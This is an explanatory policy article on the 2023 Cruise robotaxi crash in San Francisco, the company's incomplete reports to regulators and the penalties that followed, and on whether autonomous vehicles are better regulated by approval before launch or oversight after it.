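Cruise had the California permits it needed for paid driverless service in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misidentified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over to clear the lane, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

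Cruise showed officials a video of the crash the next day. The DMV later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

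Cruise's crash reports to NHTSA had also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. It then admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise could fix the driving fault more easily than it could regain the DMV's trust. It recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. Cruise estimated that the old software would have led to such a crash, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had covered about five million miles without a driver, so the chance of at least one such crash by then was between 5% and 39%. The DMV could not have expected to find the fault in Cruise's earlier record, and it needed a full account of the crash from Cruise to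 judge what else might be wrong.

### Learning before launch or after it

| What the regulator gets | Federal oversight of an ordinary robotaxi | Zoox's exemption | Approval under the UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before launch | Not required | Guidance for applicants asks for one | Required |
| Reports on crashes | Required | Required, with video | Required for serious events |
| Regular data on driving | Not required | Monthly | Periodic |
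| Burden of proof | NHTSA must show a defect | Zoox must show that the vehicle, apart from its driving, is as safe | Manufacturer must show that the ADS is safe |

Prior approval is better suited to rare dangers that a good assessor might think to ask about. Anyone reviewing Cruise's design could have asked how the car would detect whether someone was underneath it before pulling over. Any affordable amount of test driving would probably have missed the problem, though an assessor might have missed it too.

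Oversight after launch is better than approval before launch at finding frequent problems that nobody anticipated. Waymo's record of 271 million miles is far stronger evidence about ordinary crashes than anything an authority could obtain before approval, and Waymo could build that record because American law allowed it to run a large fleet. But other road users bear the risk while regulators wait for such evidence, and when a new company launches, the American system gives regulators little basis for judging whether it is comparable to Waymo or much worse.

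Both methods depend on companies being honest. A manufacturer can leave a failed test out of a safety case just as Cruise left the dragging out of its reports. Audits, access to raw recordings and penalties for false statements help with either method. A regulator that has both the safety case and the driving record can also check one against the other.

NHTSA comes closest to having both with Zoox, but that arrangement may not last. The agency is rewriting all eight of the standards that Zoox's vehicle does not meet, and says individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it finishes. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, and Axios reports that the company expects not to need one. Unless Congress or NHTSA adds new requirements first, the next company with such a vehicle could certify it and launch without the monthly reports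 and operating limits that Zoox must accept.
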